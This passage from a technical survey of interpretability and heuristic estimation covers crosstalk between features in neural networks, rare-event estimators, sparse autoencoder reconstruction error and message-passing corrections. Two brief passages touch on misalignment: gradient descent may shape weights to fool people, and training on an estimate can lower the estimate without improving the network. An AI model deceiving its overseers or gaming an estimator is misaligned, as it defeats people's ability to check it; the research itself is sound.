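Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same networks and distributions but scored the estimates without first adjusting them. They found that QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. They argue this happens because whitening removes correlations but does not make a and b independent, and because language models' activations contain extreme values that survive whitening. For instance, if a and b were never extreme on the same input, QLD would still pair their extreme values and count outputs the network never produces.

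Their own method starts with a population of activation vectors, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes randomly altered copies of them, and repeats this with a stricter cutoff each round. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round. If each of seven rounds kept a tenth of the vectors, the estimate would be one in ten million.

Parulekar and Liu draw the altered copies from a distribution they fit to real activations. It has heavier tails than a Gaussian but treats the whitened coordinates as independent. They acknowledge that this is still an independence assumption, although an explicit one that others can replace.

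When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did better than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer networks and nearly tied with it on the two-layer network. QLD did better when the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. The new method's estimates were closer to the truth overall but varied more from token to token.

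Tail shape also mattered. In tuning runs, replacing the heavy-tailed distribution with a Gaussian typically made the loss about five times larger. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to a mismatch in the tails of the fitted distribution, not to inadequate exploration of it. Some of the error therefore comes from the distribution's shape (claim 4), and their comparison does not fully separate this from the effect of dependence between coordinates. The true probabilities are also uncertain, because Wu and Hilton's reference count would include only about four occurrences of an event with a probability of one in a billion.

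### Training on an estimate

Wu and colleagues used cumulant propagation to train a network, not just to score a finished one. In what they call mechanistic distillation, a small student network learns to imitate a larger teacher. Ordinary distillation runs both networks on sampled inputs and adjusts the student to reduce the difference between their outputs. Mechanistic distillation instead uses the two networks' weights to estimate the average difference, then adjusts the student by gradient descent to reduce that estimate.

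The teacher had random weights and four hidden layers of 16 neurons each, while the student had four hidden layers of 8 neurons each. Mechanistic distillation worked well but was slightly less efficient than ordinary distillation with a similar amount of computation per step. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because their guarantees cover random networks, not partly trained ones. Training could have given the student correlations that the estimator did not track.

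Another possible explanation is the networks' small size, because cumulant propagation does poorly in narrow networks even when their weights are random. Under the conjectured (L/n)^K scaling, each additional order of cumulant would reduce the error by only a factor of two in a student with four hidden layers of eight neurons each, compared with a factor of 64 at width 256. Measuring the estimator's error on the student before and after training would help separate the effect of training from that of width.

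Training a network on an estimate, unlike scoring a finished one, lets gradient descent lower the estimate without improving the network, by finding weights for which the estimate is too low. If the estimator ignores correlations in crosstalk, it does not penalize harmful ones, so the student's real error could rise while its estimated error falls. Sampling the student's real error during training would reveal this for common inputs, but not for failures too rare to appear in the sample.

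## Measurements in language models

Researchers do not have a list of a language model's features, so they have measured overlaps between the directions they can identify, the part of the activations that current tools fail to explain, and how later layers respond to small changes in activations. These measurements are relevant to the noise model, but they do not directly test whether crosstalk terms are independent over inputs.

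### Overlaps in the output layer

A language model's output layer holds one direction for every token, and therefore gives researchers a complete list of directions. The model scores each token by taking the inner product of its direction with the final activation vector. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) treated tokens as features, rescaled their directions to length one, and measured the overlap between every pair. They did this for models from four open families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters.

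The average squared overlap was roughly 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, although the data were too noisy for a linear fit. Random directions give the same average, but 1/m is also close to the smallest average possible when features far outnumber dimensions. With 50,000 tokens in 1,000 dimensions, random directions have an average squared overlap of 0.001, and the minimum is 0.00098. An average near 1/m is therefore consistent both with random directions and with directions that training has packed as efficiently as possible.

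The spread of the overlaps is more informative. In the most even arrangement, all overlaps have the same size, while for random directions the sizes have a standard deviation of about 0.6/√m. In Liu and colleagues' toy models, the overlaps among strongly represented features varied much less than random ones when all features were about equally common. When some features were far more common than others, the overlaps could vary more than random ones. Rare features also had larger overlaps with one another, and in some models their average squared overlap was near 1. Training had clearly shaped these overlaps, even though the average squared overlap among strongly represented features was still about 1/m.

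In language models, correlations in the data should also affect the overlaps. Liu and colleagues give the example of "I like", which could continue with "cats" or "dogs". They argue that training on such text should pull the two tokens' directions together, so they expect each token's overlaps to have a small positive sum instead of cancelling. They do not measure this sum.

A slightly positive average overlap would matter in a layer where many features are active at once. If overlaps in 1,000 dimensions averaged 0.01, that average would account for only a tenth of the mean squared overlap of 0.001, so it could easily be missed in noisy data. But with 100 other features active at value 1, the crosstalk would have a mean of 1, as large as the signal, while the noise model would predict a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.3.

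Tokens are also an imperfect substitute for features. Liu and colleagues' calculation uses one correct token at a time, so it never includes several simultaneously active features whose crosstalk could be correlated. Their measurements do not cover the middle layers, where a model probably represents many features at once.

### Random-looking weights

Even if we could measure the overlaps for every feature and their sizes looked random, that would not establish claim 2 (uncorrelated terms). Suppose feature 1 has an overlap of +0.03 with 500 other features and −0.03 with another 500. These 1,000 features form 500 independent pairs, and the two features in a pair always occur together, each with value 1. If the two features in each pair have opposite overlaps with feature 1, the crosstalk on feature 1 is always zero. If they have the same overlap, its variance is twice the noise model's estimate.

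Swapping directions between features turns one of these layers into the other. This changes neither the collection of overlaps nor the singular values of the weight matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches inputs along different perpendicular directions. If features occurred together in groups of ten instead of pairs, the variance could be anywhere from zero to ten times the estimate. The variance depends on which features occur together, which is determined by the inputs.

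The same problem affects comparisons with random-matrix theory, which predicts the distribution of singular values for a matrix with independent random entries. Departures from this prediction can reveal learned structure, but a match does not show that the layer acts on its inputs as a random matrix would, because rotating the input directions leaves every singular value unchanged.

For example, a large square matrix with independent random entries, scaled to preserve an input's squared length on average, has singular values ranging from nearly 0 to about 2. It multiplies an input's squared length by about four along its most stretched direction and by almost zero along its least stretched one. If training rotates the matrix so that common inputs lie along one of these directions, the output variance will be far from the prediction for a random matrix, but the singular values will not change.

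Gaussian equivalence can hold even when the spectrum departs from the random one, as it did in Ba and colleagues' analysis of a single training step, so such a departure is not decisive either.

### Replacing autoencoder errors with random vectors

Measurements on real inputs can include correlations that cannot be found from the weights alone. Many such measurements use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. The difference between the original vector and this sum is the reconstruction error.

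In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether an autoencoder's reconstruction error acts like random noise in GPT-2 small. He replaced activations with either the autoencoder's reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. The reconstruction changed the model's next-token predictions roughly two to four and a half times as much as the random point did, which suggested that autoencoders were making systematic errors in directions that affect the model's predictions.

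Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that much of the gap came from the choice of random vector. Gurnee's vectors were equally likely to point in any direction, but real activations vary much more in some directions than others. Lee and Heimersheim therefore tried using the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in the data, and separately the difference between two Gaussian samples with the same covariance as real activations.

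Using about 2 million tokens, they found that both alternatives generally changed the predictions by about as much as the reconstruction error did. The effects were nearly identical in layer 6, but the match varied a lot between layers. They compared average effects, which could hide differences on individual inputs. The revised result suggests that random vectors with a realistic covariance often reproduce the average damage from reconstruction error, while noise spread equally over all directions does not.

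Even when its average matches, the error can depend on the activation. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested for this in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and in Llama 3.1 8B. It fitted linear predictors on 150,000 of about 247,000 activation vectors and evaluated them on the rest. Depending on the autoencoder, the activation predicted 15% to 72% of the variance of the error vector. The activation typically predicted 70% to 95% of the variance of the error's squared length, though less in the first and last few layers. Both figures would be zero if the error were independent of the activation.

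The reconstructions in Gemma were about 10% too short, which explains only part of the linearly predictable error. The predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation, so most of it pointed in other directions.

Larger autoencoders mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. In the middle layers, with the number of active directions fixed, the part of the error that a linear predictor could not explain stayed roughly constant as the autoencoders grew. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the language model's performance recovered roughly in proportion to that part's size, so neither part was harmless noise.

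*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still described reconstruction errors as "poorly understood" and cited a finding that they can degrade a model as much as cutting its pretraining compute to 10%. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces part of the error to the training objective. One direction can account for most of the variance in a layer, so an autoencoder can score well by reconstructing that direction. If the direction accounts for 90% of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, the fraction of the remaining variance it misses is about ten times the fraction it misses overall. Removing the direction before training and restoring it afterwards reduced the damage to the model by up to 44% in cases where that direction dominated.

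### Reconstruction error and crosstalk

Reconstruction error can be zero when crosstalk is not, and vice versa. In the earlier example of three directions at 120° in a plane, an autoencoder that had learned all three could reproduce the activations exactly, but each active feature would still add −1/2 of its value to the readouts of the other two. If several features instead have perpendicular directions and the autoencoder has missed one, there is no crosstalk, but there is a reconstruction error whenever the missing feature is active.

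The correlations that Engels and colleagues found may therefore come from missing features rather than crosstalk. Even so, an estimator that takes its features from an autoencoder cannot safely treat the reconstruction error as noise independent of the activation.

Crosstalk can also be calculated from the autoencoder's own directions, but those directions may not be the network's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on synthetic data with 3,200 known features. Three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of these three matched only 3 features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The fourth recovered 99.9% of the features in this setting but only 43% in another.

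Shi and colleagues note that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Overlaps between such directions would look random whatever the language model had learned, so random-looking overlaps in a high-scoring autoencoder are weak evidence about the model.

### Do later layers correct errors?

Even a perfect measurement of crosstalk in one layer would not show how later layers process it. The networks that Hänni and colleagues designed need layers that remove crosstalk before it builds up. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) looks for such correction in trained language models.

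Their main experiments used Gemma-2-9B and 30 prompts of five tokens each. They took the activation vector at the last token in layer 2, rotated it towards a chosen direction without changing its length, and ran the remaining layers. They then measured how far the activations in the second-to-last layer had moved. Small rotations had almost no effect, but the effect grew rapidly beyond a certain angle. Lee and Heimersheim had seen a similar plateau in GPT-2 small.

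A plateau shows only that the model tolerates small changes. Feature-specific correction should also make the model more sensitive to a change along one feature than to an equally large change spread over several. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore took pairs of directions and compared each direction with mixtures of the two. For each pair, they recorded the angle at which the effect reached half of the less responsive direction's maximum.

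They described the response to a change v in the activation with the formula

R(v) = F(Σ_i w_i |f_i · v|^p).

Here f_i is a unit vector along direction i, w_i is the model's sensitivity to that direction, and F converts the sum into the size of the response. The exponent p determines how much the response depends on whether a change is concentrated in one direction. For two perpendicular directions with equal sensitivity, an even mixture must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a change along one direction to have the same effect. This factor is 1 when p = 2 and about 1.12 when p = 3, and it approaches 1.41 as p increases.

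### Why p = 2 is not enough

When p = 2, the sum inside F is vᵀAv, where A = Σ w_i f_i f_iᵀ. A is an m × m matrix regardless of the number of features, so it has at most m nonzero eigenvalues and only m perpendicular principal directions. The sum therefore cannot single out each feature's direction when there are many more than m features.

If all the eigenvalues are equal, the model responds equally to every direction. This happens with the three directions in the plane when their sensitivities are equal, because the squares of v's components along them always sum to 1.5 times v's squared length. If the eigenvalues differ, some mixtures of highly sensitive features cause a larger response than the least sensitive features do alone. In both cases, the model fails to respond more strongly to every feature than to every mixture. Under the formula, this kind of correction requires an exponent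 above 2, which removes this restriction.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim estimated p for three kinds of candidate features and three kinds of control. The contrastive directions came from differences between matched prompts, such as sentences about a man and the same sentences about a woman. The searched directions came from MELBO, a method that looks for directions with a large effect on later layers.

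| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Average p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Most active in a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| Searched (MELBO) | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Differences between randomly paired activations | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Greatest variance (principal components) | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Uniformly random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

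The control with randomly paired activations is especially useful because it preserves the covariance that Gurnee's random vectors lacked. Contrastive directions still had a clearly higher exponent than this control. When the researchers rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily to about 2. Contrastive directions also had average exponents between 2.24 and 2.63 when the researchers changed the layer, the response measure or the model. The other five models were Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B.

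At p = 2.3, an even mixture of two directions must be only about 5% larger than a change along one direction. If the formula also held for changes spread equally over 1,000 perpendicular features, the change would have to be about 1.6 times as large, or 3.2 times at p = 3. These larger figures are extrapolations, because the experiments did not test mixtures of more than two directions.

The true exponent may be higher, because the candidate directions probably only approximate the model's features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this on a toy network with 1,024 neurons and 4 to 16 times as many known features. The true feature directions gave p between 3 and 3.4. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features gave 2.3 to 2.6, close to the values in language models. This supports their explanation, but it does not show that training produces error correction,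 because the toy network's weights were random. Its designers only fitted two scaling constants and chose how many weights were nonzero.

The plateaus in language models have other possible explanations. Training may have made the models more generally robust, or later layers may move any unusual activation back towards the usual range. The difference in p would still indicate that the model responds differently to the candidate directions. But a high p is not enough to identify a feature, since some directions chosen for their high p in preliminary searches did not otherwise behave like features.

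### What suppression does to an estimate

The experiments added artificial changes to activations, so they do not measure how much naturally occurring crosstalk language models remove. If later layers do suppress crosstalk, an estimator that passes it on unchanged will overestimate its effect, and the error will accumulate through the network.

If a layer suppresses small crosstalk, the error from ignoring that suppression depends on the tail of the crosstalk distribution. Suppose the layer removes crosstalk smaller than 0.3 in magnitude and passes on anything larger unchanged. If the crosstalk is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, only about 3% of its variance gets through. An estimate that ignored the suppression would overstate the remaining variance by a factor of about 34.

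Suppression also makes correlations more important. If correlations between terms double the standard deviation to 0.2, the variance increases fourfold at the layer's input and about 70-fold at its output. An estimator that included the suppression but assumed independent terms would greatly underestimate the crosstalk that reaches later layers.

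## Detecting correlated crosstalk from totals

Correlations between pairs of features affect how large crosstalk becomes, but measuring their combined effect does not require a list of the pairs. All the crosstalk on feature i passes through the activation vector h, because

c_i = w_i · h − x_i.

Its variance is therefore

Var(c_i) = w_iᵀ H w_i − 2 w_i · κ(h, x_i) + Var(x_i),

where H is the covariance matrix of h, and κ(h, x_i) lists the covariance of x_i with each entry of h. In a layer with one million features and 4,096 dimensions, H has about 17 million entries, and the covariances between h and all the features add about 4.1 billion numbers. The layer has about 500 billion pairs of features, more than a hundred times as many.

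The noise model's estimate, Σ G_ij² Var(x_j), does not require the pairs either, because it equals w_iᵀ H₀ w_i − Var(x_i), where H₀ = Σ_j Var(x_j) w_j w_jᵀ is the covariance matrix h would have if the features were uncorrelated. Dividing the measured variance by this estimate gives a variance ratio for each feature. The crosstalk terms partly cancel if the ratio is below 1 and reinforce one another if it is above 1. If all N terms have the same variance and every pair has correlation r, the ratio is 1 + (N − 1)r.

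In the earlier example of three directions in a plane, with exactly one feature active on each input, H is half the identity matrix and the covariance of h with x_1 is w_1/3. The crosstalk on feature 1 therefore has variance 1/2 − 2/3 + 2/9 = 1/18. H₀ is a third of the identity matrix, so the noise model gives a variance of 1/3 − 2/9 = 1/9, and the ratio of the actual variance to the noise model's is 1/2. The example also tests claim 3, since the covariance of the crosstalk with the signal is w_i · κ(h, x_i) − Var(x_i) = 1/3 − 2/9 = 1/9.

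To get only the ratios for a fixed set of readouts, one can store even less by computing c_i on each input and keeping running totals of c_i and c_i². The larger table gives the variance along any direction without another pass over the inputs, which is useful because a later layer may read feature i along a different direction.

This assumes the feature values are known. If they come from a sparse autoencoder, w_i · h − x_i also includes a contribution from the part of h that the autoencoder missed, which could raise the ratio even if the listed features are uncorrelated. Repeating the calculation with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of h would show how much of the result comes from the missing part.

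### How many inputs it takes

The sample variance of n near-Gaussian values has a relative standard error of about √(2/n), so 200 inputs are enough to measure the variance to within about 10%. With a thousand crosstalk terms, a correlation of 0.001 between every pair roughly doubles the variance of their total, which 200 inputs would easily reveal.

The same correlation is much harder to find in a single pair. A sample correlation has a standard error of about 1/√n, so reducing it to 0.001 takes a million inputs. Searching all 500 billion pairs would take about 50 million inputs, because in a smaller sample many unrelated pairs would look just as correlated by chance.

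The same set of inputs can be used to test a million variance ratios, but some ratios will be off by chance. With 200 inputs, the most extreme ratios would be off by about 50% even if no features were correlated, compared with about 5% with 20,000 inputs.

Sparse crosstalk takes larger samples to measure. If nearly all the crosstalk on a feature comes from one other feature that is active on one input in a thousand, measuring the crosstalk's variance to within 10% takes about 100,000 inputs, of which only about 100 contain the other feature.

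### What a ratio of 1 can hide

Suppose that on one input in 10,000 the crosstalk terms line up and produce a total ten standard deviations above the mean. These inputs add only 1% to the variance, so the ratio hardly changes. But they make a total more than five standard deviations above the mean about 350 times as likely as the noise model predicts.

Dependence that involves more than two terms at a time can leave the variance unchanged. Ten independent coin flips with values +1 and −1 give an example, if we form every product of one or more of them. Any two of the 1,023 products are uncorrelated, so their sum has a variance of 1,023, as the noise model predicts. But the sum is 1,023 when all ten flips are +1, and −1 otherwise. So on one input in 1,024, the sum is 32 standard deviations above its mean, which would essentially never happen with a Gaussian. A running total of c_i³ would reveal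 this, but only if the sample included some of those inputs.

The ratio can also be 1 when crosstalk cancels in one group of features and reinforces in another. Calculating the variance separately for each group would reveal the difference, but this requires choosing suitable groups first.

### What a sampled correlation proves

ARC would not let an estimator use these measured ratios directly. Its rule is that mechanistic estimates must never assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen, either in a network's outputs or in its parts. If a neuron in layer 6 and a neuron in layer 8 are correlated on 100 inputs, the estimator may not assume that they are correlated in general. This holds even if the 100 samples come from a mechanistically calculated model of layer 4.

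ARC illustrates the rule with the earlier function that is +1 or −1 depending on an integer's number of prime factors. Suppose someone evaluates it at 1,000 integers up to 2^30 and gets +1 for 600 of them. Sampling would estimate the average over all integers up to 2^30 as 0.2. A mechanistic estimator that assumes the other values are uncorrelated, with mean zero, would give 200/2^30, or about 0.0000002, because it does not use the checked values to predict the rest. It can check randomly chosen integers, as long as it does not assume that the others resemble them.

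The rule exists because gradient descent has optimised the network's weights to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them. Nothing has optimised natural data in that way, so ARC lets an estimator use samples to describe the inputs. For example, if the inputs come from a Gaussian with an unknown mean, it can estimate the mean from T samples and then calculate the network's average output from its weights. The squared error is proportional to 1/T, as it is when running the network on the samples, but smaller by a constant factor.

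In Prieto and colleagues' autoencoders, the features are words in the input, so counting how often two words occur together describes the data, and the rule seems to allow it. In a language model, earlier layers compute the feature values in a middle layer, so a covariance measured there partly describes the network, and the rule forbids generalising from it.

The rule seems stricter than necessary for averages over ordinary inputs, because a random sample supports conclusions about the distribution it came from, however the network acquired its weights. It makes more sense for rare failures. In the earlier example with overlaps of 0.4 and −0.4, a sample in which features 2 and 3 always occurred together would give a variance ratio of zero. An estimator that relied on this ratio would miss the crosstalk when feature 2 occurs alone. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the group's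 new focus on outperforming random sampling. An estimator that copied its correlations from samples would share sampling's weakness on rare inputs.

### Coincidences that need a reason

Even under ARC's rule, a ratio far from 1 suggests that the weights contain structure the estimator has left out. According to ARC's no-coincidence principle, there must be a structural reason when something happens that a heuristic estimate makes extremely unlikely. One of ARC's examples is a network whose behaviour is many standard deviations from an estimate that works for random networks. The ratio doesn't identify the missing structure, which the estimator still needs.

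ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns an informal idea of the mathematician Timothy Gowers into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which map each 3n-bit input to its own 3n-bit output. It would be surprising if no input ending in n zeros produced an output ending in n zeros, because about 2^n inputs would do so in a circuit that acted like a random permutation. For n = 10, the chance that none would is around 10^−445. The conjecture is that some fast program can confirm this property in every circuit that has it, given a suitable short piece of advice about the circuit, and that for 99% of random circuits no advice makes the program accept.

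*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. This makes the conjecture easier to refute, since a counterexample to any stronger version would show that either the conjecture or the assumption is false.

If the conjecture is true, advice exists, but people may not be able to find it. ARC notes that most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient procedure can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, its crosstalk could cancel for a simple reason that nobody could discover from the finished weights. ARC therefore wants to watch structure form during training.

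Some coincidences are expected by chance and need no further explanation. Hilton points out that ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten should happen by luck. Similarly, among a million features, about one should have a variance ratio so extreme that it had only a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. Ratios need an explanation only if they are more extreme or more numerous than this.

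### Errors an estimator could have predicted

In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) argue for a related requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. They write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π. In their example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5 and leaves the guesses for the other digits at 4.5. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is the true value, 78.

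Before it sees the first proof, the estimator should expect its next estimate to be 90 on average. If it expected 95, it should already have answered 95. In general, for any subset Π′ of the arguments in Π,

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

Christiano and colleagues call this property iterated estimation, after the law of iterated expectations in probability theory. A related property, error orthogonality, requires the estimator to give an estimate of zero for the correlation between its error on one quantity and its estimates of others. Suppose an estimator has an argument that related features tend to cancel one another's crosstalk, but still returns the noise model's variance for every feature. It could then predict that its estimates are too high and that the errors tend to be largest where the estimates are largest, so it should already have lowered those estimates.

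It is difficult to turn this principle into a usable test. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by treating questions about its own output as a special case, without estimating anything else well. Christiano and colleagues therefore also considered a property called accuracy, which replaces the estimator's opinion of its errors with their actual average over a distribution of problems. For a chosen predictor X, accuracy requires

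E[(Y − G(Y | Π)) X] = 0.

Linear regression on several predictors satisfies this condition, but the coefficients can be infeasible to calculate. Christiano and colleagues show that, for the average product of correlated Gaussian variables, finding the coefficients is at least as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logic problem.

Another test case is estimating the permanent of a matrix. Regression can combine three reasonable estimates into a negative one even when every entry of the matrix is positive, which means the permanent must be positive too. ARC rejected accuracy as a formalisation of the principle and has not found a satisfactory replacement. There is therefore no agreed rule for combining several overlapping patterns of correlated crosstalk into one estimate.

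### Scores for individual connections

Researchers who trace circuits in language models need to know which apparent connections between features are interference weights. In its 2025 circuit-tracing work, Anthropic multiplied each connection's weight V by a measure of how strongly its source and target features are active together. Expected attribution uses the source's average activation, counted as zero on inputs where the target is inactive. Target-weighted attribution is

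V × E[source × target] / E[target].

Suppose the target has value 1 on one input in a thousand and 0 on the rest, and the source has value 1 on 80% of the inputs where the target is 1. If V is 0.5, the expected attribution is 0.0004 because the target is rare. The target-weighted score is 0.4, the average contribution when the target is active. Both scores are zero for features that never occur together, however large V is.

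Olah and colleagues compared both scores with two simpler ones, the size of the weight and how often it has an effect. In toy models, they removed each weight in turn and counted it as real if the loss rose by more than 0.0001. They plotted each score's precision (the share of selected weights that are real) against its recall (the share of real weights selected). The results looked much more promising when they replaced recall with the selected weights' total benefit to the loss, since missing many unimportant weights then matters little. Removing every weight in turn is impractical in a large model, where ten million features would have 100 trillion possible connections.

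In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) rewrote a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Using about 537 million tokens of text, they scored each connection by its estimated effect on the output probabilities, a score they describe as quite similar to the attribution scores. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Its score was about a thousandth of those of the token's most effective connections. Removing the 70% of connections with the lowest scores raised the model's loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38. The connections with the very highest scores were overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful ones were mixed in the middle of the range.

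Attribution scores also have drawbacks. *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that target-weighted attribution can differ greatly from the underlying weights and depends on the dataset used to calculate it. Under ARC's rule, it would also count as an inference from samples. Unlike the variance ratio, both scores need a separate statistic for every pair of features that occur together.

They also judge each connection alone, so they can't show that two contributions cancel. Turner and colleagues found an example in a feature that responds to line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive connections came from positions in the text, which suggested that position determined when it was active. But information about position reached the feature by two paths, one direct and one through attention, which made large contributions that nearly cancelled. A linear fit of one contribution against the other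 had a slope of −0.993 and explained 91% of the variance. These figures imply that the noise model, which treats the contributions as independent, would have overestimated the variance of their sum about twentyfold.

### Resampling and errors that cancel

A resampling test can show whether such dependence affects the network's output. The test combines the contribution of one group of features on one input with that of another group on a different input, then runs the rest of the network. Each contribution keeps its own distribution, but the two are now independent. QLD recombined parts of activations in the same way to obtain more samples, whereas this test compares the recombined activations with the real ones.

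In the example with overlaps of 0.4 and −0.4, the crosstalk is always zero, but resampling the two features separately makes it about as large as the noise model predicts. Resampling can also detect dependence that the variance ratio misses. For example, the sum of the 1,023 coin-flip products is nearly always −1, but resampling each product separately gives a sum with a typical size of 32.

Causal scrubbing uses resampling to test explanations of how a network works. If an explanation implies that certain differences between inputs don't affect some part of the network, the test runs that part on another input that differs only in those ways. The explanation passes if the average loss hardly changes.

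A wrong explanation can match the original loss if its errors cancel. Suppose it leaves out one mechanism that lowers the loss by 0.1 and another that raises it by 0.1. Resampling both may leave the average loss unchanged. In a random sample of connections from Turner and colleagues' model, the total harm from harmful connections was about 8% of the total benefit from helpful ones. If the connections didn't interact, an explanation that left out all the harmful ones could also leave out about 8% of the benefit and still match the original loss.

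A search for the smallest explanation with a low loss would tend to favor such omissions. Turner and colleagues cite a related warning from Drori, who studied transformers trained to have mostly zero weights. The circuits found in them were small and interpretable but could still misrepresent what the models compute.

Comparing the outputs on each input, instead of the average loss, prevents improvements on some inputs from offsetting errors on others. But errors can still cancel within a single input. Suppose the explanation being tested is that neither feature 2 nor feature 3 affects the readout of feature 1. If both features are always taken from the same replacement input, their crosstalk cancels and the explanation passes the test. Resampling feature 2 alone exposes the error, because the readout shifts by 0.4 whenever feature 2 appears or disappears.

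## Including correlated crosstalk in an estimate

After a test detects correlated crosstalk, an estimator still needs a description of the correlations to account for them. A list of every correlated pair would be far too long in a large layer, so the description must be shorter. Sometimes the estimation procedure itself creates the correlation, and a single number can correct for it. The remaining correlations come from training, so their description has to capture how training changed the weights.

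### Crosstalk that an estimate causes

Compressed sensing is the problem of recovering a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a much shorter list of measurements. Reading sparse features from a layer's activations is the same problem, with the activation vector h as the measurements and the feature values x_j as the unknown numbers.

*Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* (Donoho, Maleki and Montanari, 2009) begins with the usual readouts, w_i · h = x_i + c_i, and treats the crosstalk c_i as Gaussian noise. A threshold sets small readouts to zero and shrinks the others slightly, which gives a first estimate of every feature. The procedure then subtracts the estimated features from h and reads each feature again. Crosstalk now comes only from errors in the estimate, so it should shrink with every round.

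In practice this procedure recovers fewer features than the noise argument predicts, because the estimates depend on the overlaps. Suppose feature 1 is active. It adds crosstalk G_1j x_1 to the readout of feature j, and if that readout passes the threshold, the crosstalk becomes part of the estimate of x_j. When the procedure subtracts this estimate from h, the readout of feature 1 loses G_1j² x_1. Because the overlap is squared, these losses always reduce the signal and do not average out. In 1,000 dimensions a squared overlap averages 1/1,000, so if 100 other features have nonzero estimates, feature 1 loses about 10% of its signal.

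Approximate message passing restores what the estimate removed. In each round it computes the residual, the part of h that the current estimates leave unexplained, as

z_t = h − Σ_j x̂_j w_j + (k/m) z_(t−1),

where x̂_j is the current estimate of feature j, k is the number of nonzero estimates, m is the number of dimensions and z_(t−1) is the previous residual. The last term is the correction. A more exact method would keep a separate estimate for every combination of feature and dimension, or ten million numbers for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions. The correction has almost the same effect in large layers and needs only k/m and the previous residual.

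With the correction, we can again treat the crosstalk as independent noise. Donoho and colleagues predict the average squared error after each round by modeling the crosstalk as fresh Gaussian noise whose variance depends only on the previous error. In simulations with 1,000 unknown numbers, these predictions were accurate for the corrected procedure but not for the plain one. For 10,000 nonnegative features in 1,000 dimensions, their formula implies that the corrected procedure can recover up to about 240 active features. If all 240 have value 1, the crosstalk in the first round has a standard deviation of about 0.49, half the size of the signal.

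### When the directions are not random

The theory assumes a matrix of independent random entries with mean zero. Caltagirone, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2014), in *On Convergence of Approximate Message Passing*, gave the entries a small positive mean and found that the procedure could diverge. With 10,000 features, of which a tenth are active, the procedure never converges if the mean exceeds about 3% of the entries' standard deviation.

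A mean of that size gives every pair of features an extra overlap of 0.001. In this setting, with about 3,000 dimensions, the random overlaps are about eighteen times larger. But the extra overlaps all have the same sign, so over 1,000 active features they add up to 1. Errors that share a sign therefore carry over to the next round without shrinking, and if the sum exceeds 1, they grow.

Subtracting the mean from the matrix solves the problem in this case. In simulations by Caltagirone and colleagues, updating one feature at a time instead of all at once also restored convergence, but they do not expect this to work for every matrix.

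*Approximate Message Passing algorithms for rotationally invariant matrices* (2020) covers a wider class of matrices, whose eigenvalues can follow many distributions but whose eigenvectors point in random directions. Its first correction subtracts the average eigenvalue times the starting vector. The remainder is Gaussian, with a variance proportional to the variance of the eigenvalues.

The correction for reusing random weights doesn't account for what training stored in them. In the earlier example of the pseudo-inverse memory, half the eigenvalues are 1 and half are 0, so the formula gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, as the noise model did. This estimate is wrong for the stored patterns because those patterns determined the eigenvectors.

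### One shared direction

The matrix with a small positive mean has a single component that all the features share, and the rest is random. An estimator for such a layer can treat the shared component separately and presume independence only for the remainder.

Suppose a layer has 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, with directions

w_j = 0.1 u + 0.995 r_j.

Here u is a unit vector common to all features, and the r_j are random unit vectors perpendicular to it. Any two features have an overlap of 0.01 from the shared direction plus a random part of about 0.03. Half the inputs are dense, with each feature active on 1.5% of them, and half are sparse, with each feature active on 0.5%. Active features have value 1, and within each kind of input the features are independent. Over all inputs, any two features have a correlation of only 0.0025.

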